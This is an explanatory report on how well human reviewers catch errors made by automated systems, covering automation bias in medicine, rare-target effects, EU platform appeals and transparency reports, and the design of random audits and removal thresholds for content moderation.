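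## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Every routing rule relies on people to correct the machine's mistakes. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The rule sends 150 of the decisions, including 30 of the errors, to human reviewers, who catch 70% of the errors they see. They correct 21 errors and miss nine. The other 20 never reach them, so 29 errors remain, and 20 would remain even if the reviewers caught every error they saw.

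Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly overturn 10% of the 120 correct decisions in their queue, they add 12 errors and the total rises to 41. The net effect of review is then only nine fewer errors.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a machine's errors than their test scores suggest, because people and machines can find the same cases hard. Suppose reviewers judge 90% of plain posts correctly but only 30% of subtle ones. In a test where 5% of the posts are subtle, they score 87%. If a third of the machine's errors escalated to them involve subtle posts, they catch only 70% of those errors. Operators should test reviewers on the machine's actual mistakes rather than on an ordinary mix of posts.

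Some things are hard to find however often someone looks. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. On some displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. The experiment tested one person looking twice, but a second person would probably also miss a target that is hard in itself. Review works much better when the cases that are hard for the machine are easy for people, as with Meta's near-identical images of a false headline and a corrected one.

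### When errors are rare

A reviewer checking an accurate machine has few errors to find, and people often miss rare things. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with simulated baggage screening, in which people looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

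People are especially likely to miss extremely rare targets. In a game about airport security, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammogram readers in their clinic, where cancer is rare, and in a setting where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the other setting. This is stronger evidence than the game because the readers were professionals and the cancers were the same.

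People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of these misses to drifting attention, based on tests of 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays.

Better machines therefore reduce uncaught errors by less than their error rates suggest. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors and reviewers miss 20% of them, so 20 get through. A new machine makes 20 errors, but reviewers miss 40% of them, so eight get through. That is a large improvement, but at the old miss rate only four would have got through.

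A gate can counteract this by raising the share of errors among the decisions people review. In the opening example, 5% of all decisions are wrong, but 20% of those in the review queue are. The effect would be much weaker in breast screening. Wolfe calculated that if about 0.4% of women screened have cancer and software removes half of the scans, only 0.8% of the remaining scans would show cancer (Diagnostic Imaging (2025)). To reach 10%, the software would have to clear 96% of scans without missing any cancers.

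### Automation bias

Reviewers usually see the machine's answer along with the case, so they can be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

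| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans on which the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain. All the radiologists received suggestions on every scan, so nobody knows how many of those 12 scans they would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the system was simulated, and a hospital would probably not keep software that was wrong on 30% of scans.

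*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that tested the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

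The software also wrongly marked 14 healthy scans, but readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of these scans compared with 21%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone. Only two did so with the software, perhaps because the low suspicion scores on its marks (35% or less) reassured readers.

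The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would reduce false alarms and increase missed cancers. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first. Eye tracking gives some evidence of automation bias, since readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the software had missed (0.44 times a second versus 0.47), but this difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity.

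Rejecting a wrong mark may be easier than finding something that the software left unmarked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the result is tentative. It fits the advice of the mammography researchers, who want vendors to prioritize avoiding missed cancers because readers can dismiss false marks. But the median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

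Written advice can mislead doctors as well. In 2025, the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave doctors in Pakistan optional advice from ChatGPT on six cases. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the wrong advice reduced accuracy on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

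Patel describes this result as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had AI. The trial shows how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with right advice. It doesn't show whether they would do better without any.

Other experiments show that correct advice can help a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. In a study of rare blood diseases, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain (*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases and the Impact of Their Diagnostic Outputs on Physicians*). The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025)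 reported on a reader study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer.

Whether machine advice helps reviewers overall depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time alone, 88% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The advice then improves their overall accuracy only if it is wrong in fewer than about 21% of cases. Machines often exceed that error rate on the cases a gate escalates, so showing their answers to reviewers may do more harm there than on ordinary cases.

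### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

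| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI advice usually improved people's performance. But when the AI was better at the task than the people, letting them make the final decision gave less accurate results than the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In a test of the same design that used pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

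These results count against having people approve every decision of a machine that outperforms them. They count less against a gate, which sends people only the cases where the machine is weak and a person is more likely to be the better judge. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but too uncertain to show a benefit.

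The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so a reviewer with the final say probably makes the results worse on more tasks today.

### Field evidence from colonoscopy

In a laboratory, researchers can make errors common, and nobody's health depends on the outcome. Colonoscopy provides evidence from ordinary clinics. Software marks possible growths on live video, and the doctor decides what each mark shows. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

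Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 44.7% of colonoscopies with the software and 36.7% without it. Doctors in the MASAI breast-screening trial also found more cancers with AI. However, Zhou's own hospital tried a similar colonoscopy product for three months, found no significant difference and stopped using it.

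Regular use of AI might also weaken the skills that doctors need without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

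The study was observational, and the earlier and later patients differed. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But Zhou notes that there may be other differences, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

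A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
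|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. The 36.3% figure after its removal partly reflects which doctors did most of the later examinations. In a model that adjusts for differences between the doctors, they performed about as well after the software was removed as before they had it. By then they had also gained up to two years of practice, which could hide some loss of skill.

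The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Polish study estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (95% interval 11% to 47%). The Norwegian intervals include falls of up to 21% for inexperienced doctors and 24% for experienced ones, though for polyps rather than adenomas. A 15% fall in the odds would fit both studies and would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 25%. The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors lost it altogether and may have adapted.

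Some evidence suggests that trainees may gain skill from working with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but not established. An organisation that relies on people to take over when its machine fails could check whether they have kept their skills by having them handle some cases unaided.

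### Designing the reviewer's task

Organisations can reduce automation bias by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Recording both judgments also lets an operator see how often reviewers change their minds and whether the changes are improvements.

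Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only their stated confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. This method also saves no time, because the reviewer has to do the whole case first, so a platform might reserve it for serious decisions such as closing an account.

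Planted test cases with known answers can help reviewers find rare errors. Many countries require airports to project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners learn at once if they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In a normal session, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. The researchers added test displays that all contained a T, either spread through the session or mixed with displays without a T in a single block. Both versions helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays, without a noticeable increase in false alarms.

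In a further experiment, the test cases helped mainly with the type of target they contained. A platform that plants only old slurs may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting old slurs but not new ones. The benefit seems to come from making people believe that targets are more common, not from the feedback alone. The method has drawbacks. Test displays made up a sixth of the students' work, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment using bursts of common targets produced more false alarms.

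Planted cases also measure how often reviewers catch errors. An operator could insert 100 cases in which the machine's displayed answer is wrong. If reviewers correct 70 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%, which is precise enough for the arithmetic at the start of this section. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as the machine's real ones, or the test will overstate the catch rate.

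Whether a second reviewer reduces errors depends on how the operator combines the two judgments. In the opening example, reviewers are right on 90% of plain posts and 30% of subtle ones. If either reviewer's objection is enough to overturn the machine, two reviewers catch 25 of the 30 escalated errors, compared with 21 for one reviewer. But they also wrongly overturn about 23 correct decisions instead of 12, so the total number of errors rises from 41 to 48. If a third reviewer decides when the first two disagree, the total falls to about 32.

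Nearly all of that gain comes from fewer wrongly overturned decisions. Most reviewers are wrong on the subtle posts, so a majority vote slightly lowers accuracy there. Adding a reviewer who knows the dialect or the rule better would help with those posts, but adding more people with the same training doesn't. The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't see each other's answers, since seeing them would make their judgments less independent.

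Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which double review reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases did not detect more cancers than double screening, so an organisation that already has two independent readers shouldn't replace one of them with planted cases.

Explanations are less useful to reviewers than they seem. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when the machine's output is hard to check. A fluent explanation of why a post is hateful may persuade a moderator without giving her anything to verify. An explanation that points to the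 exact words and the rule they supposedly break would at least let her compare the two.

Explanations may work better if reviewers learn whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten of the 74 studies had given participants such feedback. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, without practice. People who received explanations but no feedback did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). People who received both explanations and feedback seemed to do better than that baseline (g = 0.30), but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

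No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. Feedback is easy to try where the correct answer soon becomes known, as when a patient develops sepsis. When trained reviewers disagree about an online post, there may be no accepted answer, so feedback would have to be based on a panel's decision.

### Moderators' time and disturbing material

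Extra time helps reviewers when it lets them get more information. A radiologist can judge a scan in 25 seconds because most of what she needs is in the image, but a moderator may have to read a whole conversation to tell a threat from a joke. Forcing people to slow down isn't enough to improve review. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which making people respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

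Suppose a moderator judging an ambiguous post is right 60% of the time after 30 seconds with the post's words alone, and 90% of the time after two minutes with the surrounding conversation. With the costs used for Chow's rule (20 for an error and 0.5 for each 30 seconds of review), the extra 90 seconds costs 1.5 and prevents 6 in expected harm. For an obvious spam post, the extra time might raise her accuracy only from 98% to 99%, which would prevent 0.2. A single time target for all posts therefore gives moderators too little time for ambiguous posts, too much for obvious ones, or both. It is better to set targets by type of case and let moderators exceed them.

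A moderator's attention may also drift well before the end of a long shift. At 30 seconds a post, she reviews 840 posts in seven hours. Becker and colleagues suggest that test cases spread through a shift could show when a moderator's performance drops and she needs a break.

Disturbing material can harm the people who review it and make them less accurate. A moderator who watches violent videos all day may look away, turn off the sound or decide after the first few seconds, and so miss the detail that separates a witness's recording from propaganda. Blurring images or showing them in black and white protects moderators somewhat but hides information, so they need to be able to restore the original.

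If distress makes moderators quit, their replacements will have less experience. In medicine, inexperienced readers followed wrong advice most often, and the same may be true of new moderators who see a machine's decision on each post. Meta's plan to use machines for repetitive review of graphic material would spare people much of this exposure but also leave fewer experienced moderators to notice the machines' errors.

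Breaks and limits on exposure reduce the hours available for review. Suppose a team is busy 90% of the time, and its employer replaces 5% of its reviewing hours with breaks. The team is then busy about 95% of the remaining time, and the average time to a decision rises from 5 minutes to 9.5, by the queue formula used earlier. To protect moderators without making users wait longer, the employer has to hire more moderators or send them fewer posts.

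## Appeals and audits of automated decisions

Some machine errors never reach a reviewer, and reviewers miss some of those that do. An organisation can look for the remaining errors by letting people appeal against decisions that affect them, or by checking a random sample of its own decisions. Appeals correct individual mistakes, but only a random sample shows how often the system is wrong.

### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

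A platform's *reversal rate* is the share of appealed decisions that it overturns. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, and users appeal 200 of the wrong removals and 475 of the correct ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, its reversal rate is about 30% (200 of 675), although only 5% of its removals were wrong.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 removals were wrong, but users were less likely to appeal, so there are still 675 appeals. The reversal rate is still 30%, while the error rate is 20%. The appeals only establish a minimum error rate. If the 200 reversals were right, at least 2% of the removals were wrong.

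In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million, according to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta was therefore probably removing more acceptable posts, but nobody outside the company could tell how many, because willingness to appeal varies a lot between people and groups. Davy compares this to unreported crime, though platforms have an advantage over the police because they hold all the posts and can sample them.

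Missed violations are even harder to find through appeals. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* lists 1,588,819 appeals from people who had uploaded content or advertisements, and 221,090 from people who had reported someone else's. TikTok reversed 945,095 restrictions on uploaders but took down only 12,976 items after a reporter appealed. (It warns against dividing these outcomes by the number of appeals, because some cases run over from one quarter to the next.)

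TikTok's actual ratio of wrongful removals to missed violations may be lower than the 73 to 1 found on appeal. TikTok notifies uploaders when it removes their content, but a missed violation leads to an appeal only if somebody sees the post, reports it and then objects to TikTok's answer.

### Appeals in the EU

Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions directly to platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The right to appeal matters because it led to nearly 50 million corrections. But the 30% isn't the error rate of moderation in general, for the reasons above, or of automated moderation, because people made some of the original decisions.

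An appeal can correct little if it only repeats the first check, as the appeal over the Al-Shifa video did. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that platforms should have qualified staff ensure fair decisions on complaints.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, which is faster and cheaper than court. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of cases they closed. Closed cases include some that end without a ruling. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), published that February, reports 59 closed cases from the previous six months. The settlement bodies disagreed with TikTok in 17, agreed in 13 and made no formal decision in 29. They therefore ruled against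 TikTok in 29% of closed cases, or 57% of the cases they decided.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* separates the two kinds of case much better. The centre, one of the settlement bodies, judges whether a platform followed its own policies. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made more than 10,200 decisions, but it could review the content in only 2,907 of them.

| What the platform had done | Cases in which the centre reviewed content | Share overturned |
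|---|---|---|
| Left up content that someone had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Adding these to the cases it reviewed would give an overturn rate of 88%, which would mostly measure how often platforms fail to supply content. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. The few cases with content may not be typical, so the 35% in the table is weak evidence about suspensions in general.

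Even the 59% isn't an error rate. More than 1,000 of the disputes about content left up came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and the centre overturned the platform in 68% of those. Such organisations presumably choose clear cases. Their disputes can still help locate a weakness. One of the three, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms hadn't assessed at all. That result would give a platform good reason to check a random sample of Slovak posts.

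The centre's decisions aren't binding and took 65 days on average. Of the three organisations' cases, the centre knows of only a handful in which a platform acted on its decision.

### TikTok's 2.5 million wrongful removals

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today (2026). Automated systems removed 93.8% of them without human review, and TikTok stated that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". These figures imply that about 2.5 million of roughly 105 million automated removals were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. A true error rate one percentage point higher would mean about another million wrong removals.

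TikTok doesn't explain in the quoted statement who confirmed the decisions. Global Dating Insights mentions "subsequent checks", which could mean appeals, audits or both. TikTok's earlier reports show that the method can affect the reported accuracy. *DSA Transparency report September 2023* (2023) defined accuracy as the share of appealed items that TikTok didn't reinstate, and gave a figure of about 94%. In the next quarter, TikTok counted every decision that it had "upheld or maintained", which appears to include those that nobody appealed, and reported 98.6%.

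TikTok had also begun to count restrictions, such as keeping a video out of recommendations, and these outnumbered removals by nearly five to one. The error rate fell from 6% to 1.4% at least partly because TikTok changed what it counted. A wrongful removal that nobody contests doesn't lower accuracy under the later definition, so a platform could raise its reported accuracy by making it harder to appeal.

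Accuracy had reached 99.2% in TikTok's report *Digital Services Act* (August 2025). It fell to 97.6% in the following six months, but it's hard to know what the fall means because TikTok added comments to its removal figures and had to use a new EU reporting template.

Figures for videos alone suggest a higher error rate. ITWeb reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million, or 4.8%. This is twice the 2.4% that TikTok reported in the EU, even though it excludes wrongful removals that TikTok never reversed. The comparison is rough, because people made some of the worldwide removals and the error rate may differ between regions. Still, unless comments are much easier to judge than videos, 2.5 million is probably too low.

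### What eight platforms reported

Transparency reports covering the second half of 2025 were the first for which platforms had to use the same template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the template should let outsiders compare platforms and check their reports against the EU's public database, where platforms record each restriction they impose.

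*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) applied this check to eight large platforms, using 630 million database records, and found problems at all eight. The table shows what the platforms reported about their automated moderation. *Precision* is the share of the system's actions that were right, so low precision means many wrongful removals. *Recall* is the share of violations that the system caught, so low recall means many missed violations. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave permitted posts alone.

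| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is almost useless for judging moderation because nearly all posts are permitted. If one post in 100 breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is 99% accurate. The accuracy of Facebook's moderation systems rounds to 100%, although they miss almost half of all violations.

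According to YouTube's recall figure for users' content, its automated systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. The figure is probably this low because of what YouTube counted. For example, if it counted only removals without any human involvement, a violation that a machine flagged and a person then removed would count as missed.

The table also includes TikTok's 93.8%, but as recall, whereas the press had described it as the share of violating content that automated systems handled without human review. If TikTok had counted the permitted posts that its systems rightly left up, its accuracy should be close to 100%, as at Facebook. If it had counted none of them, its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of 91.7%, almost exactly what it reported. So TikTok probably measured recall only among violations that it had found by some means, which would explain why both descriptions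 fit the same number. Violations that neither its machines nor its moderators noticed wouldn't count as missed, so the true recall would be lower.

About 91% of TikTok's records in the EU database concern fully automated decisions. Using that share instead lowers the estimate of wrongful removals only slightly, from 2.5 million to 2.4 million.

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall must be at least about 89% accurate. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or used different samples.

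The EU rules require these measures for each of the 24 official languages, which would help to reveal differences between languages that an average hides. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, so a figure for Belgium can't show whether a system works better in French than in Dutch.

The database and the reports also differ on how much moderation is automated. In their reports, Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of automation, but they marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible given that X typically acted on the day the content appeared. The totals differ too, as YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on users' content on its own initiative and under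 its own rules, but only 170,000 appear in the database.

Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which decisions a machine made. They also can't check whether a decision was right, because the database doesn't contain the posts. Davy traces part of the problem to a 2020 consultation in which the Commission asked companies which figures they already published. The Act's final list of required figures consists mostly of counts and closely resembles the list in that questionnaire. He wants large platforms to publish precision and recall with their risk assessments. The new reports partly do this, but the numbers mean little unless platforms also publish how they measured them.

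### Checking a random sample

A random audit can estimate both kinds of error. Suppose a platform handles a million posts, removing 10,000 and leaving up 990,000. An audit could work as follows:

1. The platform draws 400 posts at random from those it removed and 2,000 from those it left up. A single sample of all posts would contain very few removals.
2. Reviewers judge each post, with the surrounding conversation, without seeing the machine's decision.
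3. They conclude that 20 of the 400 removed posts should have stayed up, and that 6 of the 2,000 others should have come down.
4. The platform scales these results up. A 5% error rate among 10,000 removals means 500 wrongful removals, and 0.3% of 990,000 means 2,970 missed violations.

The machine's removals have a precision of 95%. It caught 9,500 of an estimated 12,470 violations, so its recall is 76%. The estimate of missed violations is very uncertain because it depends on only six posts. The number missed could plausibly be from about 1,100 to 6,500, which would put recall between 60% and 90%.

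The relative uncertainty depends mainly on how many errors the audit finds. If it finds k errors, the 95% relative margin is roughly ±1.96/√k, so a margin of 20% requires about 100 errors. The table shows how many posts reviewers would have to check on average to find 100 errors. It is based on 30 seconds of review per post.

| Share of posts with an error | Posts to check | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
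| 5% | 2,000 | 17 hours |
| 2.4% | 4,200 | 35 hours |
| 0.3% | 33,000 | 280 hours |
| 0.05% | 200,000 | 1,670 hours |

Measuring wrongful removals therefore takes fairly little work. To check a 2.4% error rate separately in each of the EU's 24 official languages, a platform would need to review about 100,000 posts, which would take about 120 moderators one day. TikTok has more than 3,600 moderators for the EU, so it could easily do this several times a year. Measuring missed violations takes far more work because they are so rare among permitted posts.

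Checking more of the posts that are likely to contain errors saves work. In the example, the platform might check 1,000 of the 40,000 posts it left up that have the highest violation scores, and 1,000 of the other 950,000. If it finds 50 violations in the first sample and one in the second, weighting each result by the size of its group gives 2,000 + 950 = 2,950 missed violations. But the estimate of 950 is based on one violation, and the true number in that group could be between about 25 and 5,300. Confident mistakes about new slurs and unfamiliar dialects are in this low-scoring group, so the platform shouldn't check too few of its posts.

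Auditors make mistakes too, and these can greatly inflate the reported error rate when true errors are rare. Suppose 2.4% of removals are wrong and auditors judge any post correctly 95% of the time. They will recognise most of the wrongful removals but also object to 5% of the rightful ones, so they will report an error rate of 7.2%, three times the true figure. If a second auditor independently rechecks every apparent error and both must agree, the reported rate falls to 2.4%. If one in every 1,000 posts left up is a violation, three auditors must agree for the reported rate to come close to the true one. The real improvement would be smaller, because auditors often find the same posts difficult.

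An audit's result depends on who judges the posts and how carefully. This may partly explain why Facebook and Instagram reported precision of 96% and 97% in the EU, while Meta put the worldwide share of correct removals at just over 90% and 87% for the third quarter of 2025. The worldwide figures may also include human decisions, and languages in which moderation is worse.

### Changing thresholds after an audit

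The average precision isn't enough to set a removal threshold. With the costs used for Chow's rule, a machine should remove posts by itself only if it is right more than 92.5% of the time. In the audit example it is right 95% of the time, so the threshold seems safe. But suppose the platform audits the removals separately by score and gets these estimates:

| Violation score | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Share right |
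|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 7,000 | 100 | 98.6% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 140 | 93.0% |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 1,000 | 260 | 74.0% |

More than half of the wrongful removals come from the tenth of posts with the lowest scores. The platform should raise its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 and send those 1,000 posts to reviewers. This would cut wrongful automatic removals from 500 to 240. The middle group narrowly passes. If the 93% comes from a sample of 400 posts, the true figure could easily be 91%, so the platform should check more posts from that group before it decides.

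The threshold for leaving posts up works the same way. If the machine leaves up every post that scores below 0.075, and an audit finds that 12% of posts just below that score break the rules, the platform should lower the threshold so that reviewers see those posts.

Changing the threshold can't fix every error that an audit finds. Suppose a classifier gives posts containing a new slur a score of 0.02, like most harmless posts. A threshold low enough to catch them would send nearly every post to reviewers. The platform would do better to label examples of the slur for training and send posts containing the word to reviewers until the classifier has learned from those examples.

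Appeals can help a platform decide where to audit next, because they arrive quickly and cost nothing to collect. A sudden rise in successful appeals, like the one Davy found at Meta, is a good reason to sample recent removals under the same rule. An audit can show how many errors appeals miss. If it implies 500 wrongful removals and users got 200 of those posts back on appeal, appeals corrected 40% of the errors. If the share is 60% in one language and 5% in another, speakers of the second language may not know how to appeal or expect it to work.

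### Models trained on reviewers' decisions

TikTok's automated systems and Meta's language models both learn from human reviewers' decisions. This usually improves them, but it can also lead a platform to judge its systems by how well they match reviewers' habits.

Suppose 1,000 posts quote a slur to condemn it. The rules permit all of them, but hurried reviewers remove 600. A model trained on these decisions may learn that removal is the most likely outcome for such posts and remove all 1,000, making 400 more mistakes than the reviewers did.

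If reviewers wrongly removed 60% of a group of posts that should all have stayed up, a model that removes all of them will agree with the reviewers 60% of the time. A model that correctly leaves them all up will agree only 40% of the time. A platform that grades models by their agreement with past reviewers would therefore choose the worse model, and more labels from the same reviewers wouldn't help. A report that a new system makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers is convincing only if someone other than those reviewers decided what counted as a mistake.

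The problem can also grow over time. Automation bias makes reviewers' decisions more like the machine's, and the next model learns from those decisions, so measured agreement between people and machines rises even if neither has become more accurate. Treating removals that nobody appealed as correct training examples has a similar effect, because the model learns to repeat its mistakes about people who rarely appeal.

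Old decisions also mislead a model after a change in the rules, just as they do when a harmless word becomes a slur.

To guard against these problems, a platform can set aside a test set of randomly chosen posts. A panel with time and context decides each post under the current rules, without seeing what the model or the original reviewer decided. The platform grades both its models and its reviewers against the panel's decisions, and regularly adds recent posts to keep the set current. The panel's decisions must stay out of the training data, because a model trained on them would appear more accurate than it is. When the panel splits on a post, the platform could record the split instead of forcing a single answer, and avoid counting either decision as a clear mistake.

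## Permission and approval for software agents

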